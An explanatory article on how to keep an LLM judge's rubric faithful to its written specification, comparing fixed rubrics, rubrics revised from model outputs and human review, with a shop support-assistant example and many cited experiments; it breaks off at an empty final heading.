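# Keeping an LLM judge's rubric true to its specification: fixed rubrics, rubrics derived from model outputs, and human review

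## Specification, rubric, judge and human label

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of an AI system. It reads the output and written instructions about what a good output looks like, then returns a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Developers use LLM judges because a summary, a medical answer or a research report has no answer key that a simple program could check it against, and because human grading is slow and expensive. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, list three uses for these judges: measuring how well a system performs, improving a model (the judge's scores can serve as a reward in training), and labelling or producing data. A grading mistake can therefore put a model in the wrong place on a leaderboard or, in training, reinforce the wrong behaviour.

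The judge's instructions usually come as a rubric, which is a set of written criteria and a rule for combining them. A criterion is an item that the judge can answer separately, and a criterion phrased as a yes/no question is called a check. Writing criteria can take a lot of work. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

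In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the source material, one output and a numbered list of checks, and is told to judge the output only against the source. It answers Yes or No to every check, and a rule then turns the answers into a verdict. In this paper, a single No fails the output. The rule matters as much as the wording of the checks. For one rubric, keeping all the judge's answers but allowing one No raised the share of correct outputs that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

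A specification is the original statement, written by people, of what counts as an acceptable output, and the rubric is meant to express it. Faithfulness is the degree to which verdicts under the rubric match what the specification requires.

### A shop's support assistant

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers users' questions from documents the shop supplies. The staff have written a one-sentence specification that requires the documents to support every claim a user would act on but allows the assistant to make light inferences. They use it to write three checks.

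1. Do the documents state or directly imply every claim that a user would act on?
2. Does every date, amount and condition in the answer agree with the documents?
3. Does the answer leave out steps, exceptions and options that the documents never mention?

An answer passes only if the judge replies Yes to all three.

Some answers are easy to judge because anyone applying the specification would fail them. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy gives 30 days for electronics.

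In a harder case, a user writes that a pair of earbuds arrived on 3 March and that the box is open, and asks whether they can still return them. The documents contain two relevant lines: customers may return electronics within 30 days of delivery, and the shop does not take back hygiene products once opened. The assistant replies: "Yes. Earbuds are electronics, so you have 30 days from delivery, until 2 April."

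Working out the date takes only arithmetic, so nobody would object to the assistant doing it. The step from earbuds to electronics is more doubtful. Most people would make it without noticing, which is roughly what "light inference" means. But earbuds go in ears and the box is open, so if the shop applies its hygiene rule, the user pays to post a parcel that the shop sends straight back. Two careful members of staff could therefore disagree about whether the same answer meets the specification. The first check doesn't settle the question, because it uses "directly imply" where the specification uses "light inferences", and the two phrases have similar but not identical meanings.

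### Three links that can break separately

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI evaluation a framework that social scientists use to measure contested things such as democracy or ideology. It distinguishes four levels: the background concept (everything people might mean by, say, a trustworthy answer), an explicit definition, the instrument that measures it, and the measurements. Here the specification is the definition, the rubric and the judge together make the instrument, and the verdicts are the measurements. Testing a judge cannot settle whether the shop has chosen the right definition, which is for the people responsible for it to debate. Once they have a definition, the rubric text has to match the specification, the judge has to follow that text, and the judge's verdicts have to match those of a person applying the specification.

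A rubric stops matching its specification when its criteria require something the specification does not. An example much like the shop's comes from RAGTruth, a public collection of model responses in which human annotators marked unsupported statements. Asgari and colleagues told a model that a claim counts as supported if the source states or directly implies it, and had the model write ten checks from that standard. One check forbade inferences and generalizations "that go beyond what the source directly supports". Answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, and that check failed 21 or 22 (depending on the run) of the 40 answers to questions that the annotators had accepted. One of the failed answers said that Oracle has two chief executives because Larry Ellison stepped down; according to the passages, he stepped down and named two successors. Over the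 whole set, including news summaries, the ten checks passed 41% of the responses that annotators judged faithful, while the same judge with no checks passed 81%. Much of this drop came from the rule for combining the checks, since the same ten checks passed 75% when given to the judge as a single paragraph.

A judge can follow its rubric exactly and still measure the wrong thing if the rubric's wording doesn't capture the intended concept. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) revisits an experiment on teams of AI agents in which the judge was told to flag any statement incompatible with a known fact. If an agent wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", the judge would count a hallucination, though the agent was only reporting a teammate's error. Letting agents read each other's messages seemed to raise the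 hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554. When three judges counted only the wrong values that an agent asserted as its own, the difference was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The re-scoring has not yet been checked against human labels, so the exact figure is provisional, but the flaw in the original question is clear without them.

A judge may not follow the rubric it is given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of a criterion while keeping the conversation and response the same. A judge that follows its rubric should then reverse its verdict. Theirs did so in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. These rates are weak evidence of how often current judges fail, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria.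 Newer judges can also fail, however. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested seven judges by reversing the scale's numbering, and all seven sometimes followed the numbers instead of the rubric's meaning.

Judges also differ from each other on identical material. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, three judges graded the same saved responses against the same yes/no items. The average pass rate over 14 models was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The judges can't all be applying the items correctly. By contrast, Asgari and colleagues found that three Claude judges gave the same answer to 97% or 98% of individual checks, so verdicts can follow the rubric quite closely when the checks are concrete and the judges come from one family. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because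 judges from one family may share a misreading.

A human label is the verdict a person gives an output. It is evidence about faithfulness to the specification only if the person applied the specification. If they graded with the rubric, comparing their label with the judge's verdict tests whether the judge reads the rubric as a person would, but both will miss whatever the rubric left out.

People may fail to apply the specification even when they intend to. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found undefined criteria and instructions too vague for annotators to interpret consistently. They also follow one criterion, fluency, through later work on SummEval, a benchmark of human-rated summaries. The original annotators' definition covered whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. Of three later judge prompts,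 one used a different definition, one gave none, and one kept the original but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. Researchers then compared the judges' scores with the annotators' scores as though they all measured the same criterion.

Errors in different links can cancel out, so final agreement can hide them. Suppose the shop's first check required the documents to state every claim word for word, but the judge was too lenient to enforce it. The judge would pass the earbuds answer, and so would a generous member of staff. If the shop then upgraded to a judge that followed instructions more carefully, the new judge would fail the answer and the grading would get worse.

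### What freezing the text secures

A natural response is to fix the rubric and forbid changes to it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts a human rubric into a structured checklist, then locks it with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if a single character does. Every output in the task is judged against the same wording, which usefully stops the criteria from shifting between outputs.

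A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that a rubric is faithful to its specification. If the rubric wrongly forbids light inference, the fingerprint will still match as long as the text is unchanged. Scores also depend on the judge model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the prompts and score threshold constant, replaced a judge with its successor, and had both versions score the same research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 93% of the proposals received the same score as one another, and 59% of the set ranked in the top 30% changed. The new judge still wrote a sensible, specific rationale for each proposal, so a person skimming the explanations would not have noticed the change. A swap within the Qwen family only made the judge more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation.

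*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that a judge model can also change without its user choosing to switch, because several vendors' model names are aliases that the vendor can point at a different model. To guard against this, the study had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. A judge with fixed criteria may still be stricter or softer than human raters, so Hong and colleagues fit a correction to 200 human-scored examples after locking the rubric text.

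Drift is a change over time in the standard applied, and the term is of little use unless we say what changed. It may be the rubric text, the judge, the human labellers or the outputs. The outputs change, for example, when a new version of the shop's assistant starts producing a kind of answer that nobody had in mind when writing the checks. Freezing the rubric text prevents only the first of these changes. A judge whose verdicts never change may also be measuring the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thermometer that is perfectly stable because it is welded to one reading.

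### Hard-coded and output-derived rubrics

A hard-coded rubric is one that its owners fix before grading and don't revise in response to the outputs it grades. The term doesn't refer to program code, and a model can write the rubric from a task description before the owners freeze it. Papers on training often call such rubrics static. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), for example, the static baseline scores responses against HealthBench's physician-written criteria throughout training.

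An output-derived rubric has criteria that a person or model wrote or revised after looking at outputs. The term covers three practices that otherwise have little in common.

A person may read outputs and revise the criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found users doing this as they graded, and called it criteria drift (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The person revising the criteria may also be entitled to amend the specification. If the shop's staff read the earbuds answer and decide that product categories need explicit support, they have clarified what they want, and the specification should record that.

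A model may revise the criteria from outputs alone. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that compares responses during training and adds criteria, including some about evidence, practicality and needless detail. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) classifies such methods as "self-evolving" rubrics. The model can learn from the outputs how responses differ, but not which differences matter under the specification. It has to judge that from either the specification or its own preferences.

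A model may also revise the criteria using outputs that carry human pass/fail labels, which produces a label-taught rubric. The labels hold information about the standard that the outputs lack. After Asgari and colleagues showed a model 48 labelled RAGTruth responses alongside the judge's verdicts, the model rewrote all ten checks to allow light inference. On responses the model had not seen, the share of faithful ones that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, and the judge caught nearly as many hallucinations as before. The rubric can reflect only what the labels contain, including the labellers' mistakes.

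Self-review means asking a model to improve a rubric without showing it human labels. In one form, a team gives the model the rubric text and the task description, but no outputs, and asks it to find gaps and ambiguities. Because the model sees only these texts, it fills any gap with its own idea of a good output. The resulting rubric isn't output-derived, and it isn't hard-coded either if the team repeats the exercise between rounds of grading.

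### Correct passed and flawed caught

Testing any of these rubrics requires comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's. Suppose a person applies the specification to 100 of the shop assistant's answers, and the judge grades the same 100 using the three checks. The counts below are invented.

| Person's label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 72 | 8 | 80 |
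| Flawed | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Correct passed is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Flawed caught is the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge fails, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Shankar and colleagues use almost the same two measures. Their "coverage" corresponds to flawed caught, and their "false failure rate" to 100% minus correct passed.

Accuracy, the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the human label, can hide a judge's errors. It is 87% here, but a judge that passed every answer unread would score 80% on these 100 while catching none of the flawed ones. Accuracy can also hide a judge's failure to pass correct answers. One model-written rubric in Asgari and colleagues' experiments caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy is 52% on a balanced test set, close to chance, but 89% on a set that is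 nine-tenths flawed, which is easy to end up with if you build the set by planting errors. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects agreement for chance, also combines the four counts into one figure, so it doesn't show which kind of error the judge is making.

People label only some of the outputs, because labeling all of them would make the judge unnecessary. They usually do a spot check, labeling a small sample of outputs that the judge has already graded. Some teams also keep an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with settled human labels, and have the judge grade it again at every check.

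Both rates depend on how the person labels doubtful cases. If the judge failed the earbuds answer and the staff member who labelled it read "light inferences" generously, it counts as one of the 8 acceptable answers that the judge wrongly failed. A stricter colleague would label it flawed, which would make correct passed 72 of 79 and flawed caught 16 of 21. Both rates would be slightly better than before, even though the rubric, judge and answers had not changed.

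## Writing the rubric from the specification alone

Whoever writes a hard-coded rubric has to decide what the judge should look for before seeing any outputs. This involves splitting the specification into criteria, stating what each criterion does not require, adding boundary cases, choosing a rule for combining the judge's answers, and recording which words of the specification each criterion comes from.

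### From one sentence to three checks

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators read a user's instruction without seeing any responses to it, then split it into two to ten yes/no checks, each covering exactly one constraint. The checks included requirements that the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked separately on each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only what they agreed on. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one reason to prefer yes/no checks is that people can label them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and more subjective calibration.

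The shop already has three checks, so its staff can trace each one back to the specification. All three need changes. The first should say "light inference" instead of "directly imply", to match the specification. The second covers every date and amount, while the specification covers only claims a user would act on, so an answer that got the shop's founding year wrong in an aside would fail. The third would wrongly fail an answer that told the user to pack the earbuds before posting them, if the documents never mention packing.

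Each check also needs limits, because a judge may add requirements that aren't there. One rubric in Asgari and colleagues' experiments checks whether a security report flags missing logs on one storage account, with a note that mentioning a second account is "fine but not required". A model added that phrase after seeing labelled reports, but a rubric writer who knows what is optional can include it from the start.

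Boundary cases tell the judge how to treat outputs that narrowly pass or fail a criterion. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) instructs its judge to count partial satisfaction as failure and not to treat quantifiers such as "at least" and "exactly" as interchangeable. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, accepts equivalent wording, and approximate numbers where a criterion permits them. The shop might want both conventions, since an approximate delivery time is harmless but an approximate return deadline could cost a customer a refund. If the specification doesn't settle a boundary case, the rubric's author should ask the people responsible for the specification, because any answer the author makes up becomes part of the standard.

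The repaired rubric might look like this.

| Check | Source in the specification | Not required | Boundary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the documents support every claim a user would act on, outright or by a light inference? | Support for claims a user would act on; light inferences allowed | The documents' exact wording | Adding 30 days to a delivery date is a light inference |
| 2. Does every date, amount and condition a user would act on agree with the documents? | Support for claims a user would act on | Repeating every condition in the documents | "About two weeks" agrees with 14 days for a delivery, but not for a deadline |
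| 3. Is the answer free of invented steps, exceptions and options that a user would act on? | Support for claims a user would act on; light inferences allowed | Leaving out obvious steps | "Pack the item first" is an obvious step |

The third check overlaps with the first, since an invented option is also an unsupported claim. Checking for invented options separately may help the judge detect them, but it also gives the judge another chance to fail a good answer.

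### Combining the answers

The shop fails an answer on a single No, because an invented deadline can cost the user money even if the rest of the answer is good. Many rubrics instead use a weighted share, the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. In *LifeSearch*, annotators assign the weights. More often, every criterion counts equally. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects to equal weighting because a judge can verify a length limit far more reliably than it can assess tone.

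*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, also allows negative weights for things an output should avoid. If an output satisfies two criteria worth 3 and 2 points but incurs a 2-point penalty, it scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 5, or 60%. The judge can also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the rubric's author must then decide whether to skip the criterion, give it no credit or partial credit, or count it as failed. The shop can avoid some of these cases by telling the judge to mark the second check Yes when an answer contains no dates, amounts or conditions.

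When a score is the weighted share of criteria met, minor successes can make up for an essential failure. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculated the most that a response could score if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others, and found an average of 95% across 60 expert-written rubrics. Length alone can produce such a figure, since failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria lowers the score by only 5 percentage points. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could compare, less essential criteria also carried more of the score. But GPT-5.5, acting as a panel of five expert personas, decided which criteria were essential. The finding is therefore that the human experts who wrote the rubrics disagreed with a model about importance, and the humans may sometimes have been right.

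If the rubric has no rule for weighing its items, the judge can make one up. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that found both responses had failed a mandatory requirement to name a real NFL quarterback, then chose the one that satisfied four of the five items.

### Looking for faults in the draft

Aich and colleagues also sort rubric faults into nine types, which they derived from expert critiques of 85 rubrics. The examples below apply their types to the shop.

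| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is the answer clear?", with no account of what counts as clear |
| Ungrounded verification | "Are the prices correct?", when the judge has no price list |
| Non-atomic | One ten-point item for being accurate, polite and brief |
| Missing criteria | No check on whether the documents support the answer |
| Rigid | The answer must quote the documents word for word |
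| Redundant | Two checks on politeness |
| Hackable | A point for every document the answer names |
| Misaligned | Credit for persuading the user to keep the item |
| Miscalibrated weighting | The greeting counts for more than the return deadline |

Tracing each criterion back to the specification, as the shop did, finds rigid and misaligned criteria. Finding missing ones means listing what the specification requires and checking that a criterion covers each item. A model is a poor substitute for a person for these checks. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 540 rubrics, most with one planted fault, and correctly diagnosed 56.7%. It recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound.

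### Who writes the checks

A rubric can be unfaithful to its specification even if its author never saw an output, and Asgari and colleagues' strictness experiment shows how unfaithful it can be. They built 12 synthetic cloud environments for an AI agent that inspects a company's cloud settings and reports security weaknesses. Each environment had an inventory of the true settings, with two planted weaknesses and several minor points that a report could mention or omit. Each environment also had two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missed weakness, an invented one, a weakness placed on the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact. In total, there were 24 correct and 48 flawed reports.

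One of the researchers wrote six checks for each environment, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve from the inventory. The hand-written checks passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports, while the model-written ones passed 2 to 8%. Both full sets caught every flawed report. Showing the judge the checks as a list or a paragraph, or having it score each from 1 to 5, made little difference. Three judge models, all from the Claude family, agreed within a few points.

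The model-written checks failed correct reports because they required content that the task did not. In one environment, anyone could read a folder of payroll files, and the account holding it kept no access logs. A correct report had to name both problems. The model's checks also required it to recommend making the folder private, to mention missing resource locks or gaps in file recovery, and to attach a remedy to every finding. A security consultant might want all of that. The four checks that the model ranked highest passed only 20.8% of correct reports by themselves, so the quota of twelve checks did not cause the problem.

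The comparison between the researcher and the model was uneven because the researcher knew which weaknesses the team had planted, while the model was given only the inventory, which did not indicate that remedies were optional. A person with the same information as the model might also have asked for remedies. The experiment does show that rubric writers fill the gaps in a thin specification with their own idea of a good output.

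Even a fuller specification can still produce a rubric that is too strict. The model's instructions for RAGTruth contained the standard, but its ten checks were far too strict. The three checks that the model ranked highest passed 77.5% of faithful responses, nearly as many as the judge passed with no checks, and caught 92.5% of hallucinated ones, slightly more than the 88% the judge caught unaided. The other seven caused nearly all the additional rejections of faithful responses and added less than three percentage points to the share of hallucinated responses caught. The ten checks did less harm on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries that people labelled consistent or inconsistent. They cut the share of consistent summaries passed from 91% to 77% and raised the share of inconsistent ones caught from 76% to 84%.

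Leaving out the checks also causes problems. When asked only whether a security report was correct, all three judges passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that missed a weakness. With a general scale from 1 to 5, the result depended on the judge. When only top marks counted as a pass, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

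### How small errors add up

When every check must pass, one surplus demand is enough to fail a good output, and small errors in several checks multiply. Suppose each of *n* checks wrongly fails a share *f* of acceptable outputs, and the errors are independent. Then

correct passed = (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of acceptable outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of acceptable outputs (0.95^10) pass all ten. Someone inspecting the checks one at a time would see little wrong with any of them. For 95% of acceptable outputs to pass, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5%. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the pass rates of individual checks for 12 rubric versions, and the product came within two points of the observed overall pass rate.

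Allowing one No raises the pass rate in the ten-check example from 60% to about 91%. In the experiments, the same change raised the share of correct reports that passed one model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%, so nearly two thirds of the correct reports had failed exactly one check. Three rounds of rewording by a model had left the rate at 5.6%.

Allowing one No can compensate for a bad rubric, but it can also let flawed reports pass under a good one. In the payroll environment, the hand-written rubric caught five flawed reports, four of them through a single check. Those four would have passed if one No had been allowed, including one that described a public folder of backups that didn't exist. Removing an unnecessary check is therefore safer than allowing a No on any one check.

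*From Structure to Validity* (2026), however, found that combining the same criterion-level judgments with different weights or in a hierarchy gave no consistent improvement. The two results are compatible because one bad criterion among many changes a weighted score only a little, but decides the verdict under "every check must pass". Authors who use pass/fail rules therefore have more reason to test the rule itself.

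### Human and model authors with the same instruction

Zhang and colleagues compare human-written and model-written rubrics more fairly, because people and models both wrote criteria from the instruction alone. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of responses, and a judge has to pick the response in each pair that humans preferred. Seven judges were right 39 to 57% of the time without a rubric, 47 to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73 to 85% with human-written rubrics. Every judge gained 22 to 28 percentage points when it switched from its own rubric to the human-written one.

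The researchers also had people judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric. People chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini-written rubrics. Gemini as judge scored 83% and 54%, respectively. Changing the rubric therefore affected accuracy about three or four times as much as changing the judge.

A plausible rubric can reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that assumes 3% and fails one that asks for the rate.

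Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. The matching was strict, so some unmatched criteria may be reasonable. More computation didn't help much. Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75% with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

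The gap is probably a different size on ordinary outputs, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. They also tried the human rubrics on some held-out responses before finishing them, so those rubrics weren't written entirely without reference to outputs. The judges, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, though Claude Opus 5.5 made the same kind of mistake in the security experiment. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a model-written rubric may be worse than none. RubricBench's averages don't support this, since all seven judges did at least slightly better with their own rubrics than without. The RAGTruth result does support it, at least when every check must pass.

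A rubric written by a model may also favour model-written work. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's first rubrics for scientific prose favoured the model's own text over expert human writing. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that showing a small model, Qwen3-14B, human rubrics for similar requests can bring its criteria closer to what experts write. People can also edit a model's draft, but this takes time. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, six experts revised model-drafted rubrics in two rounds. The rubrics took about 150 hours of human work, and the team still found faults when it tried a sample of them on example solutions.

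### Using one model's rubric with another judge

A team may have one model write the rubric and another apply it. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote criteria, and several models used them to score the same outputs. The paper measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when judges give matching scores and near 0 when their scores agree little.

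Agreement on open-ended dialogue was 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On summaries of biomedical papers, it was below 0.2 for every criterion, including general ones such as relevance and clarity. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect" that carries over only partly to other models.

The judges' limited biomedical knowledge could explain much of the same result. When they applied the dataset's human-written criteria to the biomedical summaries, their scores barely correlated with human scores either (−0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue). All the models are now old, and broad criteria such as "clarity" leave more to interpretation than a check on a named fact. It is therefore safest to test a rubric again when using it with a different judge, especially where grading takes specialist knowledge.

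### Omissions the author did not foresee

Even careful human authors can't write checks for problems they haven't thought of. Asgari and colleagues added one real weakness to each inventory, outside the planted scenario and unknown to the rubric authors. In the payroll environment, it was a storage account whose access keys nobody had changed for 400 days. A previously correct report now omitted a weakness and should have failed. The hand-written rubric caught none of these 12 omissions. The judge could see the new line in the inventory, but the checks covered only weaknesses the author already knew about.

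An open check for whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory can reduce this risk. A rubric with such a check caught all 12 omissions, and the check never failed a correct report. A model added the check after seeing labelled reports from four of the environments. An author could have written it in advance if the specification required a complete report and the judge had an inventory to compare the report with.

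The shop's specification requires answers to be supported, not complete, and under its repaired rubric an answer need not repeat every condition in the documents. This allowance seemed harmless when the staff wrote it, but the earbuds answer leaves out the hygiene rule, and a judge may stop looking once it finds the line about electronics. An open check for any other line in the documents that changes the answer would lead the judge to the hygiene rule. The judge would still have to guess whether earbuds count as hygiene products, because the staff had no reason to decide that until they read the assistant's answer.

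## When people revise the criteria after reading outputs

Shankar and colleagues argue that outputs normally raise questions that a rubric's writers never considered, as the earbuds answer did. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. In criteria drift, the human graders' standard changes first, and the rubric text then changes to match. If this always happens, every hard-coded rubric contains decisions that its writers made too early.

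### The study that named criteria drift

In 2024, Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built to help developers write automatic checks. The practitioners worked with 100 tweets. For each tweet, GPT-3.5 Turbo had listed up to three well-known entities and described each in a sentence. Its instructions were to choose entities that appear in a source like Wikipedia and not to extract hashtags.

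GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants could edit, delete or add to. They then marked outputs good or bad while GPT-4 wrote several versions of each check, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge. For each check, EvalGen kept the version that best matched the participants' marks. Each person had up to 40 minutes.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to suit what the model did. Two of them, for example, had a criterion that entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained anything else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

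The hashtag rule was ambiguous. One participant noticed that the model sometimes listed "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and wondered whether the rule excluded the company or only the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Of two other participants, one didn't want Nike listed at all if it came from a hashtag, and the other wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the # character and so suited only the second.

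Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people judge outputs. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and they compare graders to courts, which keep refining a standard as new cases arrive.

The paper's main numbers come from a separate test that didn't involve the nine practitioners. It compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system that writes and selects its own criteria. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and gave it 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had labels for every output. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the flawed outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, and each set passed 61% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical calls, each caught only 33% of the flawed outputs. The product result supports letting people choose the criteria. The researchers didn't compare a revised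 rubric with a frozen one, so neither result shows whether revising criteria helps.

### How strong the case is

Teachers had a version of this argument long before LLM judges. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, notes that any list of criteria is a sample from a much larger pool. Rubrics for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from published lists. A teacher may therefore find an essay outstanding for a quality that isn't on the rubric. Counting that quality breaks an implicit contract with students, who expect to be graded only on the listed criteria, but ignoring it produces the wrong grade. Sadler adds that criteria get part of their meaning from the marker's experience with actual work, so even a complete list would not fully settle how to grade.

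His evidence is mostly conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often this happens. He limits the argument to open-ended work such as essays and designs, and excludes tasks where the listed criteria fully define quality. The shop's answers have elements of both. Staff can say in advance that a return deadline must be right, but people settle the meaning of a phrase like "light inference" case by case.

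The EvalGen study supports a weaker conclusion than the one it reports. Most participants were grading somebody else's task, so they had no specification of their own to follow. Most also started from criteria that GPT-4 had suggested. People who had spent a day writing criteria for their own product might have changed fewer of them, but the study had no such group. It also can't show that the revised criteria were better, because the only standard available was the participants' own judgement, which was itself changing.

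People may change some grades without changing their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), researchers rated the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their two ratings agreed only moderately, although the weight they gave each criterion stayed stable.

Still, the weaker conclusion is a problem for a rubric that nobody is ever allowed to revise, because even careful authors miss things, as the hand-written security rubric showed. The practical problem is how to use outputs to find such gaps without basing the standard on them.

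### Discovery and accommodation

Some revisions clarify what the specification already meant, after an output raises a case nobody had considered. Others change the standard because outputs keep failing to meet it. Both kinds feel like learning to the person making them, and both may improve agreement between the rubric and that person's grades.

The hashtag question led to the discovery that the instruction had two reasonable readings, and someone had to choose one. The change from "all" to "most" looks more like accommodation, since the participants made it after seeing how often the model fell short. They could have discovered, however, that "proper noun" was arguably too strict from the start. The prompt asked for entities found in a source like Wikipedia, which has articles on many things that aren't proper nouns, such as climate change. A revision faithful to the prompt would have replaced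 "proper noun" with "has an encyclopedia entry". Changing "all" to "most" keeps the faulty criterion and also lets a minority of the entities be anything.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the author would accept the new wording without knowing how often the model fails the old one. Clinical trials use a similar rule. An endpoint is the outcome used to judge a treatment, and researchers who change it after seeing results can pick whichever outcome makes the treatment look good. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, says a change may be credible if the decision is independent of the trial's data. He asks where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim results, and who is making the decision.

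He supports this concern with a comparison of 102 Danish trials with their protocols, which found that 62% of the trials had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary endpoint. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, a commentary on a large heart trial, adds that such changes often appear to favour the treatment under test.

Someone revising a rubric can't follow this rule strictly, because the outputs prompted the change. They can follow a looser version, in which outputs may prompt a question about the rubric but the failure rate may not influence the decision. A person who has just read 50 outputs can't forget how they went, so someone else should decide. Evans gives the same advice for trials, noting that investigators can have a "sense" of the results without any formal analysis. The shop could show the proposed wording and a made-up example to a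 colleague who is responsible for the specification and hasn't read the outputs.

Suppose the staff read 50 of the assistant's answers and come up with four changes.

| What the staff saw | Proposed change | Would the colleague accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer treats opened earbuds as returnable electronics | Assigning a product to a category is not a light inference if the category decides whether the shop takes it back | Yes. A wrong category costs the customer postage however rarely it happens |
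| 14 answers get a date, amount or condition wrong | Check 2 asks whether most dates, amounts and conditions agree with the documents | No. One wrong deadline can lose a customer the refund |
| 9 answers fail check 3 for telling the customer to keep the postage receipt | Add "keep the receipt" to the obvious steps | Yes. It is as harmless as telling the customer to pack the item |
| Several answers quote the returns policy, and the staff like this | Add a check that the answer quotes the policy | Only if the shop wants to add quotation to the specification |

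The first and third changes are discoveries, and the second is an accommodation. In the third case, the staff noticed the problem because of a high failure rate, which is a legitimate reason to review a check. But the argument for changing the check has to make sense without the failure rate, and here it does. The fourth change would add a feature of the outputs to the standard, since outputs can accidentally raise a standard as well as lower it.

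The test can fail when the colleague shares the reviser's taste and accepts a new preference as a discovery. The shop may also decide, knowing the failure rate, to tolerate more mistakes because the assistant is still useful. It is entitled to do that, but it should amend the specification and say why. If it only edits the rubric, the pass rate goes up and nobody can tell that the assistant hasn't improved.

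### What later studies add

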